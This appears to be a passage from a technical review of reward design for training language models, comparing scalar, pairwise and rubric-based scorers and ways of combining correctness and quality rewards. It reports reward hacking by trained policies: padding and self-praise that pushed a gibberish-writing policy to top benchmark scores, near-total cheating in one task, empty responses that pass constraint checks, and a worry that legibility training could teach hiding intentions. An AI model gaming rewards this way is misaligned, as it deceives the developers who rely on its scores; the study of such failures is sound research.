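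The runs with no length penalty come closer to the premise. The policy was rewarded only for correct, properly formed sentences and was otherwise free to drift. Its final preference for the shorter wording ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. Both wordings earned the same reward, so the variation seems to be due to chance. There were only three runs for each setting, but they show that a property can change a great deal even when the change isn't rewarded.

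*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that policies trained with verifiable rewards wrote shorter answers to general instructions. Their answers on AlpacaEval were 434 to 440 tokens long, compared with 668 for the base model. On maths problems, they stayed close to the base model's length. The difference in length does not establish whether the answers became better or worse.

The trend toward difficult prose is not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of the 21 comparisons that Clark and colleagues made, although the confidence intervals were clearly separate in only eight of them. The comparison does not identify the cause.

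### Prompts, penalties and rewriting

The simplest alternative to a learned scorer is to ask for good style in the prompt. This failed in the bug-fixing experiment, but the experiment tried only one instruction on a 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models may follow such instructions better, even after training on correctness.

Another remedy is GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model, known as the *KL penalty*. Clark and colleagues derive what it should do in their experiment. If β is the strength of the KL penalty and the shorter wording saves one token, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing that wording by

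e^(λ/β)

With no length penalty, λ is 0 and the factor is 1, so the policy keeps the original preference. With λ at 0.1 and β at 0.04, the factor is about 12, and a policy trained from a reference model that used the two wordings equally would use the shorter one 92% of the time. A KL penalty can stop a property from drifting by chance, but it doesn't fully prevent a change that part of the reward favors.

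Damani and colleagues found much the same in practice. They fine-tuned models on demonstrations, then trained them on the main reward with no KL penalty, a weak one or a stronger one. In the numbers task, all three policies cheated more than 96% of the time, compared with 1% for VARL. On stories, the stronger penalty kept the policy somewhat closer to human writing, though not as close as VARL did, and it lowered the win rate. Damani and colleagues point out that a KL penalty works token by token, so a response can cheat and still score well on it by reusing familiar wording.

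A simple rule is sometimes enough. DeepSeek discouraged the language mixing seen in R1-Zero by counting words, and a developer could limit the size of bug fixes by counting changed tokens. A learned scorer is more useful for faults that nobody has listed in advance or that no program can measure.

The developer could also leave the policy's style alone and have a second model rewrite its responses. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains a "translator" to rewrite a fixed model's solutions so they are easier to check. The "legibility tax" is the accuracy lost when one model must learn both to solve problems and to make its solutions checkable. Separating the two jobs improved legibility without lowering accuracy, but only by a qualitative assessment, and a proper study with human readers has yet to be done. Another reason to consider this approach, given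 in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, is that training a model's reasoning to look clear could teach it to hide its intentions.

Having a second model rewrite the policy's responses is a serious alternative to scoring them. But the developer still needs a scorer to reward the second model for clear writing. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes, particularly in code, where changing the text changes the product.

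### When correctness and prose improve together

If training on correctness usually improved the writing too, a separate reward for quality would matter less. *Minerva* offers some support for this. Alam and colleagues trained four small open models on security tasks with checkable answers, using either plain GRPO or their extension of it, MinervaRL. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score across 12 benchmarks was 48.6 before training, 56.0 with GRPO and 60.2 with MinervaRL.

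They then had GPT-5.2 compare responses without telling it which model had written each one. It scored writing quality, use of evidence from the prompt and use of security concepts. GPT-5.2 preferred MinervaRL's responses to plain GRPO's for all four starting models. Its judgments were reasonably close to human ones. On a sample of 100 examples, its agreement with the average of two human annotators was 0.63, where 1 is perfect, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.65.

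However, MinervaRL trains on more than correctness. When none of the policy's eight attempts at a problem earns full marks, the method gives the right answer to a slowly updated copy of the policy and asks it for an explanation. It then filters the explanations and fine-tunes the policy on the best ones. The filter includes a small classifier trained on a language model's judgments about faults such as incoherence and invented details. The policy whose responses were judged better had therefore received extra training on text selected for quality.

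Two of the judge's three criteria also concern substance, so the judge may have preferred MinervaRL for reasons other than its prose. Correctness and judged quality often improved together in these experiments, but the judge did not always prefer the most accurate model's responses. On Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-5.2 preferred two models trained to imitate selected solutions, although their benchmark averages were only 49.7 and 53.7.

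### How reliable the scorer has to be

The last premise depends on the kind of mistakes a scorer makes as well as how many. Suppose a scorer picks the better of two correct responses 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, good updates outnumber bad ones and the policy should still improve, though more slowly. If all the mistakes favour longer responses, the policy can raise its reward by padding, so 70% accuracy is much weaker evidence that the policy will improve.

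VARL is somewhat encouraging because its discriminator kept bug fixes small without losing accuracy. But the discriminator estimates whether a response looks human, which is useful only when the human examples are good. It can also learn to rely on the wrong features. When Damani and colleagues gave it complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories rose and fell repeatedly during training. They avoided this by giving it short summaries of plot, character and style, but a summary would usually leave out a stock phrase or an overused name.

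Judges that assess quality directly have faults too. Li and colleagues partly corrected their judges' preference for prose written by models, and warn that a policy trained with such a bias would learn to write worse. Whether a scorer is reliable enough in general is still an open question. It depends on how accurately the scorer judges the policy's own responses and how the policy exploits its errors.

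## Kinds of response-level reward model

The design of a response-level reward model largely determines which faults it can detect and how much it costs to run. Scalar models, models that write out a judgement, and rubrics overlap, but they learn from different data and miss different faults.

### Scalar models

A scalar reward model is usually the design that needs the least compute, because it processes each response once and outputs only a number. But it doesn't explain the number, and what the number measures depends on the pairs of responses in the training data. If the better-written response in most pairs is also the more accurate one, the model can't learn to separate writing quality from accuracy.

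Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed that overlap for Word documents in *DOCREWARD*. Both documents in each training pair contain the same text and differ only in layout, so neither accuracy nor wording can explain why one is better. The researchers use "structure" to mean features such as white space, margins, alignment and section breaks, and "style" to mean fonts, headings, emphasis and consistent formatting, not wording or tone.

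To make the pairs, the researchers collected human-made documents from government archives and the web, and kept those that GPT-5 scored above 8 out of 10 for structure and style. They then stripped out the formatting and had several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, write programs that rebuilt each document from its text. Models then compared their attempts with the original and revised them. This produced 69,137 documents and 117,108 pairs, covering 267 document types.

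Liu and colleagues labeled these pairs automatically. They always ranked the human-made original first when a pair included it, a rule they adopted after inspecting 100 samples. When both documents came from models, they gave another model the original and had it pick the more similar version. Its choices matched those of human experts on 92.5% of 120 pairs. DocReward therefore learned mainly from resemblance to good human layouts, somewhat like the discriminator in VARL, rather than from readers' choices.

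The reward model is a version of Qwen2.5-VL with an added layer that outputs a score. It takes page images as input and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. In one example, it scored three layouts of the same form for university staff. A layout with misaligned fields got 1.21, a tidier one with a tiny heading and no borders got 2.11, and a clear one got 5.34. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the clear layout has a 96% chance of being preferred to the tidier one, and the tidier one has a 71% chance of being preferred to the misaligned one.

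For the test, human experts ranked documents with the same text, which gave 1,443 pairs. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's κ of 0.834, whereas the copy-editors who marked "slop" hardly agreed. The larger version of DocReward, with 7 billion parameters, chose the preferred document in 82.3% of pairs. GPT-5 did so in 67.7% when it scored documents one at a time and 68.9% when it saw both together. On subject areas left out of training, DocReward's accuracy fell to 77.5%, still above GPT-5's 68.4%. But GPT-5 had no special training for this task, so the gap is stronger evidence that the training data helped than that scalar scoring is a better design.

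Liu and colleagues then used DocReward to train models that turn plain text into a Word document by writing a program. The reward was

R = T + α × G × σ(D)

T is 0 if the program fails, and otherwise measures how much of the original text the document preserves. G is 1 if T exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. D is DocReward's score, σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and α sets its weight. A document that has lost too much of its text therefore gets no reward for layout.

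| Model | Reward | Programs that ran | Text preserved (ROUGE-L) | Average human rank (1 is best of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 30% | 20.61 | 4.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Text check | 98% | 97.94 | 4.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Text check and DocReward | 100% | 97.95 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | None | 52% | 48.73 | 3.18 |
| GPT-4o | Text check | 66% | 62.15 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4o | Text check and DocReward | 78% | 74.33 | 2.02 |

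The Qwen result is clearer because the text check alone already made almost every program run, so the later improvement in rank, from 4.06 to 2.84, must come mostly from better layout. For GPT-4o, part of the improvement probably comes from having fewer failed programs. The researchers could not retrain GPT-4o, so they used a variant of GRPO that leaves its parameters unchanged. People did the ranking in both cases, so the improvement does not depend on DocReward's own scores.

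DocReward is accurate about layout because it was trained on comparisons between documents with identical text, but that training didn't teach it to distinguish true paragraphs from false ones or concise paragraphs from padded ones. It uses the words only to judge whether the layout suits them. A scalar model trained on people's overall choices can respond to layout, truth and concision, but a developer can't tell from the score which of them raised it.

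### Generative models that compare two responses

A generative reward model writes an explanation along with its verdict. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba built one for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. Given a prompt and two responses, the model identifies the type of request and writes criteria to suit it. It then compares the responses on those criteria and on four general ones: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. It gives the criteria weights that add up to 100% and finally scores each response from 0 to 10.

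None of the four general criteria is about style. The judge can account for a clumsy rhythm or a pompous tone only if it writes a criterion that covers it.

The judge started as Qwen3-32B-Base, a model without instruction training. The researchers had about 10,000 pairs of writing samples, each with a recorded preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet critiqued 1,000 of these pairs twice, once in each order. It scored the first response higher about 60% of the time, so the researchers kept only the 500 pairs for which its scores matched the recorded preference in both orders. They then trained the judge to imitate the critiques of those pairs.

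The judge was then trained with reinforcement learning. A verdict that matched the recorded preference earned 1, or less if the two scores were close, and a verdict that contradicted it earned −1. This outcome-only reward depended on the two final scores, not on whether the critique gave good reasons, so a critique could reach the right verdict by a bad argument, much as a maths solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

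A judge that compares two responses doesn't fit directly into GRPO, which needs a separate reward for each response. Jia and colleagues solved this with Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, which picks one response at random from the policy's own group as a temporary reference. The judge compares every response with it. A response that scores higher than the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1.

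Suppose the group contains four poems, A to D, from best to worst, and the judge always ranks them correctly. If B is the reference, A gets +1 while C and D get −1. If C is the reference, A and B both get +1, so this draw doesn't show which of the two is better. But over many draws, A wins most often and D least often. Swapping a poem with the reference reverses the sign of its score, so the expected advantage is about zero and the algorithm doesn't need to subtract a mean.

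A very strong or very weak reference would give nearly every response the same advantage. The researchers therefore discard lopsided groups, keeping a group of 16 responses only if between 4 and 12 of them beat the reference. Drawing the reference from the current group also raises the standard as the policy improves, whereas the policy would soon surpass a fixed reference.

All this takes much more compute than scalar scoring. A model with 32 billion parameters must write a full critique for each comparison, about 16 times per prompt. Judging every comparison twice doubled that work but raised the trained policy's score on the company's test set only from 3.84 to 3.86.

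As with other scorers, the policy isn't penalized for a habit that every response in the group shares. If every poem ends with moonlight on water, for example, that ending can't make one poem rank above another.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on two starting models, a raw one and one already fine-tuned on examples. From each, they trained one policy with the pairwise judge and another with a scalar reward model and ordinary GRPO. They evaluated the policies on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on their own test set, which a separate reward model scored.

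| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | Company test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Raw | Scalar reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Raw | Pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned | Scalar reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned | Pairwise judge | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Early in the scalar run from the raw model, the policy's responses drifted into largely unreadable gibberish, yet the policy scored highest on WritingBench. Needless explanation and praise of its own work made up about 22% of its average response, compared with about 4% for the policy trained with the pairwise judge.

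This result comes from one run, which started from a model that had not been fine-tuned on example responses. Starting from the fine-tuned model, the two methods produced policies with much closer scores. Human raters compared those two policies on 166 prompts, preferring the pairwise-trained one on 28 and the scalar-trained one on 18, and rated them the same on the other 120.

That margin is weak evidence. The raters saw no difference in 72% of cases, and if the policies were equally good, the 46 decided cases would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 18 nearly one time in five. The pairwise-trained policy beat the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning far more clearly, with 47 wins, 106 ties and 13 losses. So the training helped, but the ratings don't establish that the pairwise judge helped more than the scalar one. The two runs also used different algorithms, and the pairwise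 judge was less accurate than the scalar one on held-out pairs of writing samples.

### Rubrics and the weighted sum

Writing-Zero's judge generates new criteria for each comparison. A developer can instead fix the list of criteria, called a rubric, in advance so that the judge applies the same criteria to every response to a prompt and anyone can read and correct them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes *analytic* rubrics, which score several qualities by degree, from *atomic* rubrics, which consist only of yes-or-no questions.

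Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used atomic rubrics to train a model on questions in medicine and science. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is.

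One question in their dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. In outline, the rubric is as follows:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose corrects only part of the problem | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 |
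| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3. A response that recommends the right dose and shows its work, but neither explains the partial dose nor mentions the risk, earns 3.7 / 5.3, or 0.70. A check of the dose alone would give it 1. A weighted sum also gives partial credit when the answer is wrong. A response that uses the formula correctly but recommends the full 780 mEq at once could still earn 0.38 for the formula, the patient's data and the base deficit, although following it could harm the patient.

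If a rubric has only one criterion, the weight cancels and the reward is c. If that criterion is that the final answer matches the known one, the reward is outcome-only. Gunjal and colleagues therefore describe training on verifiable rewards as a special case of training on rubrics. A single criterion that doesn't concern the final answer, such as "the response is concise", would still score the whole response.

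Checking each criterion separately takes about 120 judge calls per prompt, because the rubrics average 7.5 criteria and the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. If the judge instead reads the whole rubric and gives each response one rating from 1 to 10, 16 calls are enough. This version also produced the best policies, but the judge weighs the criteria itself, so a developer can no longer see how much each one counted.

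The baseline was training on ratings from 1 to 10 by a judge without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, where a model marks medical conversations against criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

Some of the advantage came from extra information. The models that wrote the rubrics had seen reference answers, which the baseline judge had not. A smaller experiment, tested on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, helps to separate the two effects:

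| What the judge used during training | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer but no rubric gave about two-thirds of the full gain. A rubric written without the reference answer did about as well, so each seems to help on its own, and they help most together.

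In another comparison, policies trained on rubrics without the importance labels scored 38.8%, slightly above the 37.2% for complete rubrics. Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics made no difference, perhaps because models are poor at guessing which mistakes a policy will make.

These results are mainly about substance, since the rubrics mostly cover facts and reasoning steps, and Gunjal and colleagues hold that factual correctness should outweigh stylistic clarity. They also tried using one general list of criteria, such as conciseness, for every prompt, but it did worse than rubrics written for each question.

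### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Writer-R1* that a requirement missing from a rubric earns no direct reward, while one that appears twice under different names counts double. The ever-longer sentences of Li and colleagues' story model are an example of the first problem. A developer could add a criterion for sentence length, but only after noticing the fault.

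One approach is to learn the criteria from people's choices, since readers can often pick the better of two texts without being able to list their reasons in advance. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for long research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports, with both reports in a pair answering the same query. They kept only pairs in which both reports were good, because little can be learned about fine distinctions from easy choices. Three experts from a pool of 16 compared the reports in each pair, and the majority decided which was better.

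The researchers then trained a model to read a query and write a weighted rubric for it. A judge model scores both reports against the rubric. The rubric model's reward includes +1 if the report people preferred gets the higher weighted average, and −1 otherwise. It also includes the judge's assessment of whether the rubric is coherent and complete, and a penalty for an invalid format.

On held-out queries, these rubrics picked the preferred report 65.68% of the time, compared with 60.80% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without this training. A general rubric written by people did no better than chance, at 48.78%. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit. A rubric could exceed that limit because the labels are majority votes, and the paper's figures imply that an expert sided with the majority about 86% of the time, counting the expert's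 own vote.

The learned rubrics also worked as a reward. Training a research agent called Tongyi-DeepResearch on them raised its DeepResearch Bench score from 41.8 to 49.3, while training on GPT-5's rubrics raised it only to 43.4. Its score for readability, the part of the benchmark closest to style, rose from 44.5 to 50.8 with the learned rubrics and to 46.5 with GPT-5's. Language models gave all these scores, so we can't conclude that human readers would find the reports easier to read.

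Lv and colleagues trained the agents on 32 graphics processors but needed a separate cluster of 192 to run the judge model.

Learning from choices also doesn't fully answer the objection, because a choice between two reports can reveal only preferences about what differs between them. If every report contains the same stock phrases, those phrases can't affect the experts' choices, and the rubric writer gets no reward for adding a criterion that penalizes them.

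*Writer-R1* takes a different approach that uses no human comparisons. A model reads the writing request and proposes 15 to 20 criteria. It merges them into 5 to 8, then describes what a response must do to earn each score. Listing many candidates first should make omissions less likely, and merging them reduces double counting. The policy also receives the rubric before it writes, both in training and in use, so the criteria guide its writing as well as its reward.

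On WritingBench, the policy with 4 billion parameters rose from 0.681 to 0.863 and the one with 8 billion from 0.713 to 0.871. With rubrics that the same model wrote in a single step, the smaller policy reached only 0.766. The smaller policy's rise to 0.863 came mostly from fine-tuning on selected examples, with the rubric in view, which brought it to 0.816 before reinforcement learning. Using the rubric as a reward added the other 0.047, about a quarter of the total gain.

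WritingBench, perhaps in an earlier version, also gave high marks to Alibaba's gibberish, so the human ratings matter. Four experts gave the smaller policy 0.708, up from 0.546 for the untrained model, and the larger one 0.741, up from 0.592. These ratings are good evidence that the writing improved, but weaker evidence against the objection, because the experts used the same criteria as the automatic judges. A fault outside those criteria would not have affected their scores.

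### One response under three scorers

Suppose a landlord asks for a notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to noon. The policy writes:

> **Water shutoff: Tuesday, 9 a.m. to noon**
>
> We will be shutting off the water for plumbing work.

The day and times are right, so an outcome-only check gives it 1. The scores below are invented too.

A scalar model trained like DocReward scores how the page looks. It gives the notice 4.0, and would give the same words 2.0 if they ran together without a heading. It is not trained to lower the score for "Great news!", or even for the wrong day. A scalar model trained on people's overall choices might well give the notice a lower score for its tone, but the landlord could not tell from the score why it was lower.

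A pairwise judge compares the notice with another from the same group: "The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to noon, so please fill a jug beforehand. We wanted to reach out early to help you plan." The judge writes that "Great news!" is the wrong way to announce an interruption and that the other notice gives useful advice. It gives the first notice a 5 and the other an 8, so the first gets an advantage of −1. The phrase "We wanted to reach out" has no effect on the result because it appears in both.

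The rubric has three criteria: the notice gives the correct day and times (1.0), explains how tenants should prepare (0.7) and stays under 50 words (0.3). The notice meets the first and last, so it scores 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65. The judge marks it down for the missing advice but not for "Great news!", because no criterion covers tone. A rubric writer trained on tenants' choices might have added a criterion for tone if enough tenants had rejected cheerful notices about bad news.

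## Combining correctness and quality in one reward

A developer who has both a correctness check and a quality scorer must decide how to combine them. Let c be 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let q be its quality score, from 0 to 1. The developer has at least five options:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | c + wq, where w sets how much quality counts |
| Product | c × q |
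| Conditional bonus | c × (1 + wq), so quality counts only if the response is correct |
| Quality threshold | c, minus a penalty if a correct response has a q below some minimum |
| Staging | c for most of training, with q added only in a late stage |

VARL multiplies the correctness and quality scores, while DocReward's developers give a layout bonus only if a document preserves enough of its text. Li and colleagues also multiply, but they apply their surface factor to a rubric score rather than a correctness check.

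### Four answers under each rule

Suppose a GRPO group contains four answers to a physics problem. A is right and clear, B is right but padded, C is wrong but polished, and D is wrong and badly written. The table shows invented scores for the answers and, below them, each answer's advantage.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality, q | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
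| Advantage under c alone | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Under c + 0.5q | +0.66 | +0.36 | −0.32 | −0.69 |
| Under c + 2q | +1.13 | −0.08 | +0.23 | −1.28 |
| Under c × q | +0.60 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Under c × (1 + 0.5q) | +0.80 | +0.50 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Under c, minus 0.5 if c = 1 and q < 0.5 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

The weighted sum works well at w = 0.5, where both right answers have positive advantages and both wrong ones have negative advantages. As w grows, the advantage of C, a wrong answer, turns positive at about 1.38, and C overtakes B, a right answer, at about 1.54. B's advantage turns negative at about 1.74, and above that weight training makes B less likely and C more likely.

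A weight below 1 guarantees that no wrong answer outranks a right one, but training can still reinforce well-written wrong answers. If every answer in the group is wrong, their rewards differ only through q, so any positive w gives the best-written one the highest reward. A developer might accept this on hard problems, where most answers are wrong and the policy would otherwise learn nothing about writing. However, readers may find a well-written mistake harder to spot.

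The product never reinforces a wrong answer. But B's reward of 0.3 equals the group's mean, so B gets no reinforcement for being right. If D had been a second copy of A, B's advantage would have been −0.23.

The conditional bonus avoids both problems. With w at 0.5, a correct answer earns between 1 and 1.5, so it can't fall below the group mean as long as fewer than two-thirds of the answers are correct. When more are correct, a padded answer like B can fall below the mean, which is reasonable because the policy can already solve the problem.

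Under the quality threshold, B still has a small positive advantage, but a penalty above two-thirds would make it negative. Improvements above the threshold add no reward, so an answer with a q of 0.55 gets the same reward as A. This discards information about good writing, but it also limits how much the policy can gain from the scorer's mistakes.

If every answer in a group is correct, the weighted sum, the product and the conditional bonus all rank the answers by q alone, so the choice among them matters most while the policy still makes many mistakes. This is one argument for staging, since a policy that has learned to solve most problems produces fewer groups in which quality and correctness favor different answers.

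### Scores with no fixed zero

The example assumes that q runs from 0 to 1, but a Bradley-Terry model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. GRPO cancels that constant when the reward is a weighted sum.

In a product, adding a constant to every score changes the result. If the model scored everything on this prompt 1 point higher, the four rewards would be 1.9, 1.3, 0 and 0, and B's advantage would be +0.5 instead of 0. If it scored everything 1 point lower, the rewards for A and B would be −0.1 and −0.7, below the 0 for the wrong answers. The conditional bonus has a milder version of the same weakness.

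DocReward converts the score with σ, which keeps it between 0 and 1 but doesn't remove the constant. On a prompt where every score is high, σ is close to 1 for all the responses, so the converted scores barely differ.

### DeepSeek-R1: quality scored late

DeepSeek used both a weighted sum and staging. R1-Zero's reward was an equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, and neither discouraged the model from mixing English with Chinese.

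To reduce language mixing, DeepSeek added the language reward, which is at most 1, directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1, this is a weighted sum with w = 1, so an incorrect answer written entirely in the target language can at most tie with a correct answer in another language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but held steady with it. With the reward, accuracy on maths stayed about the same and accuracy on code fell slightly.

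DeepSeek also improved readability by filtering its fine-tuning data. It sampled solutions from a partly trained policy, kept the correct ones, and removed any whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. It then fine-tuned its base model on about 600,000 of these reasoning examples and about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing.

DeepSeek added learned preference rewards only in a short final part of the second reinforcement learning stage. It writes the reward for that stage as a sum of reasoning, general and language rewards, but the sum describes a mixed batch of prompts, in which maths problems got the rule-based reward and general questions got a score from a reward model. DeepSeek therefore never had to weigh helpfulness against correctness in the same response. Polished wrong answers to maths problems couldn't earn a helpfulness score,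 but a clear proof also had no advantage over a padded one in the same language.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, gives results for each stage. AIME is a mathematics competition, while on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard a GPT-4 judge compares the model's responses with those of another model.

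| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Base model after fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage raised scores on the two preference benchmarks by about 25 and 17 points without lowering the maths score. Reinforcement learning on reasoning alone had barely changed the AlpacaEval score and had lowered the Arena-Hard score, so the general prompts and preference rewards probably caused most of the gain. It is less clear how much the responses improved for people, because the preference labels for the helpfulness model came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared responses using Arena-Hard's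 own prompt format. Part of the gain may reflect a better fit to how language-model judges score responses.

DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because the helpfulness reward had risen while the policy's performance on competitive programming fell. Guo and colleagues say reliable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Keeping the stage short limits the damage a flawed reward model can do, but it also limits how much the policy can learn when the reward model is good.

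### Creative writing with hard constraints

Creative writing rarely has a right answer, but prompts often set rules, such as a word limit or a required sentence. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these rules as the correctness check. A Qwen model turns them into a checklist, and a response passes only if it meets every item. A scalar reward model trained on 200,000 human choices scores the writing quality.

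The reward is the writing score, minus a penalty δ if the response breaks a constraint. The penalty is recalculated for each group so that even the best-written violator ends up at least a margin γ below the new mean:

δ ≥ (n × m + n × γ − S) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of responses, k is the number that break a constraint, m is the highest writing score among those k, and S is the sum of all the writing scores. Adding a constant to every score leaves δ unchanged, so the method works with a scalar model's raw output.

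Suppose the four physics answers were advertising slogans, with C and D over the word limit. When γ is 0.1, the smallest sufficient δ is 0.925. A and B then have advantages of +0.78 and +0.18, while C and D have −0.10 and −0.85.

The method guarantees that rule-breaking responses score below the mean, but compliant ones can score even lower. Without D, the penalty would be 0.5, and the advantages of A, B and C would be +0.35, −0.25 and −0.10. Training would then discourage B, the dull slogan that obeys the limit, more than C, the lively one that breaks it. With a conditional bonus of 0.5q instead, B's advantage in the same group would be +0.28.

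If every response breaks a constraint, n − k is zero and no penalty can work. Liao and colleagues discard such groups, along with those in which every writing score is very high or very low.

They compared their method with three simpler rewards on several models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
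| Writing score only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without discarding groups | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

WritingBench and WriteEval measure writing, and the other two measure how well a model follows instructions. The WriteEval score is the share of cases in which Claude 4 Opus judged the policy's text better than the one experts had chosen as the best of six leading models' attempts.

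Training on only one signal improved what that signal measured and worsened what the other measured. With the writing score alone, responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which makes word limits hard to meet. Averaging the two signals avoided most of the harm, and RLMR did better than averaging on all four tests. If the averaging run also kept every group, the penalty accounts for only 0.21 of RLMR's 0.80-point lead on WritingBench. The other 0.59 came from discarding uninformative groups, which a developer could also do with a weighted sum. The penalty made a larger difference on IFEval, where discarding groups slightly lowered the score.

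Human experts also compared the policies' responses on 200 prompts, with ties counted separately. They preferred RLMR's response to the writing-only policy's in 45.5% of cases and to the averaging policy's in 33.5%. The abstract gives a figure of 72.75%, which matches neither result.

One of the paper's examples casts doubt on the premise that a broken constraint makes a text useless. A doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter must begin with a specified sentence. The writing-only policy wrote a warm letter without the sentence and got 3 points. The averaging policy included the sentence but wrote a formulaic letter, and got 2. Whether a lively text that breaks a constraint should score below a dull one that meets it depends on the constraint. A doctor can paste in a missing sentence in seconds, but an advertiser can't print a slogan that doesn't fit.

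### A minimum quality for each prompt

A policy can also satisfy a constraint check with a response that has almost no content. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a model built for more than 200 applications inside a Russian company. The team trained a version of Qwen3-32B to follow instructions, using programs and a model to verify each constraint. The policy soon learned to pass the checks with minimal, empty responses.

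Their remedy is a quality threshold that varies by prompt. A reward model scores a teacher model's responses to each prompt, and the mean of those scores is the threshold. A policy response that passes the checks but scores below the threshold gets a penalty. For example, if the teacher's responses to the physics problem averaged 0.5, B would lose reward and A would not.

Setting the minimum this way works even though the scores have no fixed zero, because the policy's and the teacher's scores include the same constant. The minimum also adapts to the request, since the teacher will usually give a short answer to a question that needs only one line. It is fairly strict, because some of the teacher's own responses will normally score below their mean.

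After this training, the policy's score rose from 0.787 to 0.827 on a Russian version of IFEval and from 92.5 to 94.9 on a Russian version of Arena-Hard, but fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on the company's own mix of requests. These results are for the whole training method, so they don't show how much the threshold contributed.

The threshold kept the responses from becoming empty, but Tsymboi and colleagues did not rely on one reward for everything. They trained separate policies for instruction following, for general quality and for calling software functions, and then merged the three policies' parameters. They also tried training one policy on all three rewards:

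| Training | Company requests | Russian IFEval | Russian function calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three policies, merged | 69.57 | 0.799 | 65.96 |
| One policy, all rewards | 70.27 | 0.770 | 60.88 |
| One policy, starting from the general-quality policy, with 1.7 times the training budget | 70.45 | 0.786 | 65.29 |

Merging avoided most of the interference between rewards, but the merged model was somewhat worse at each skill than the specialist trained for it. On instruction following, it scored 0.799, well below the specialist's 0.827. The results also suggest that a single policy can come close to the merged model if it starts from a good point and trains for longer, so part of the reason to merge is convenience. With merging, Tsymboi and colleagues can add a skill by training one more policy, without searching again for the right balance of rewards.

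### A weighted sum whose weights change

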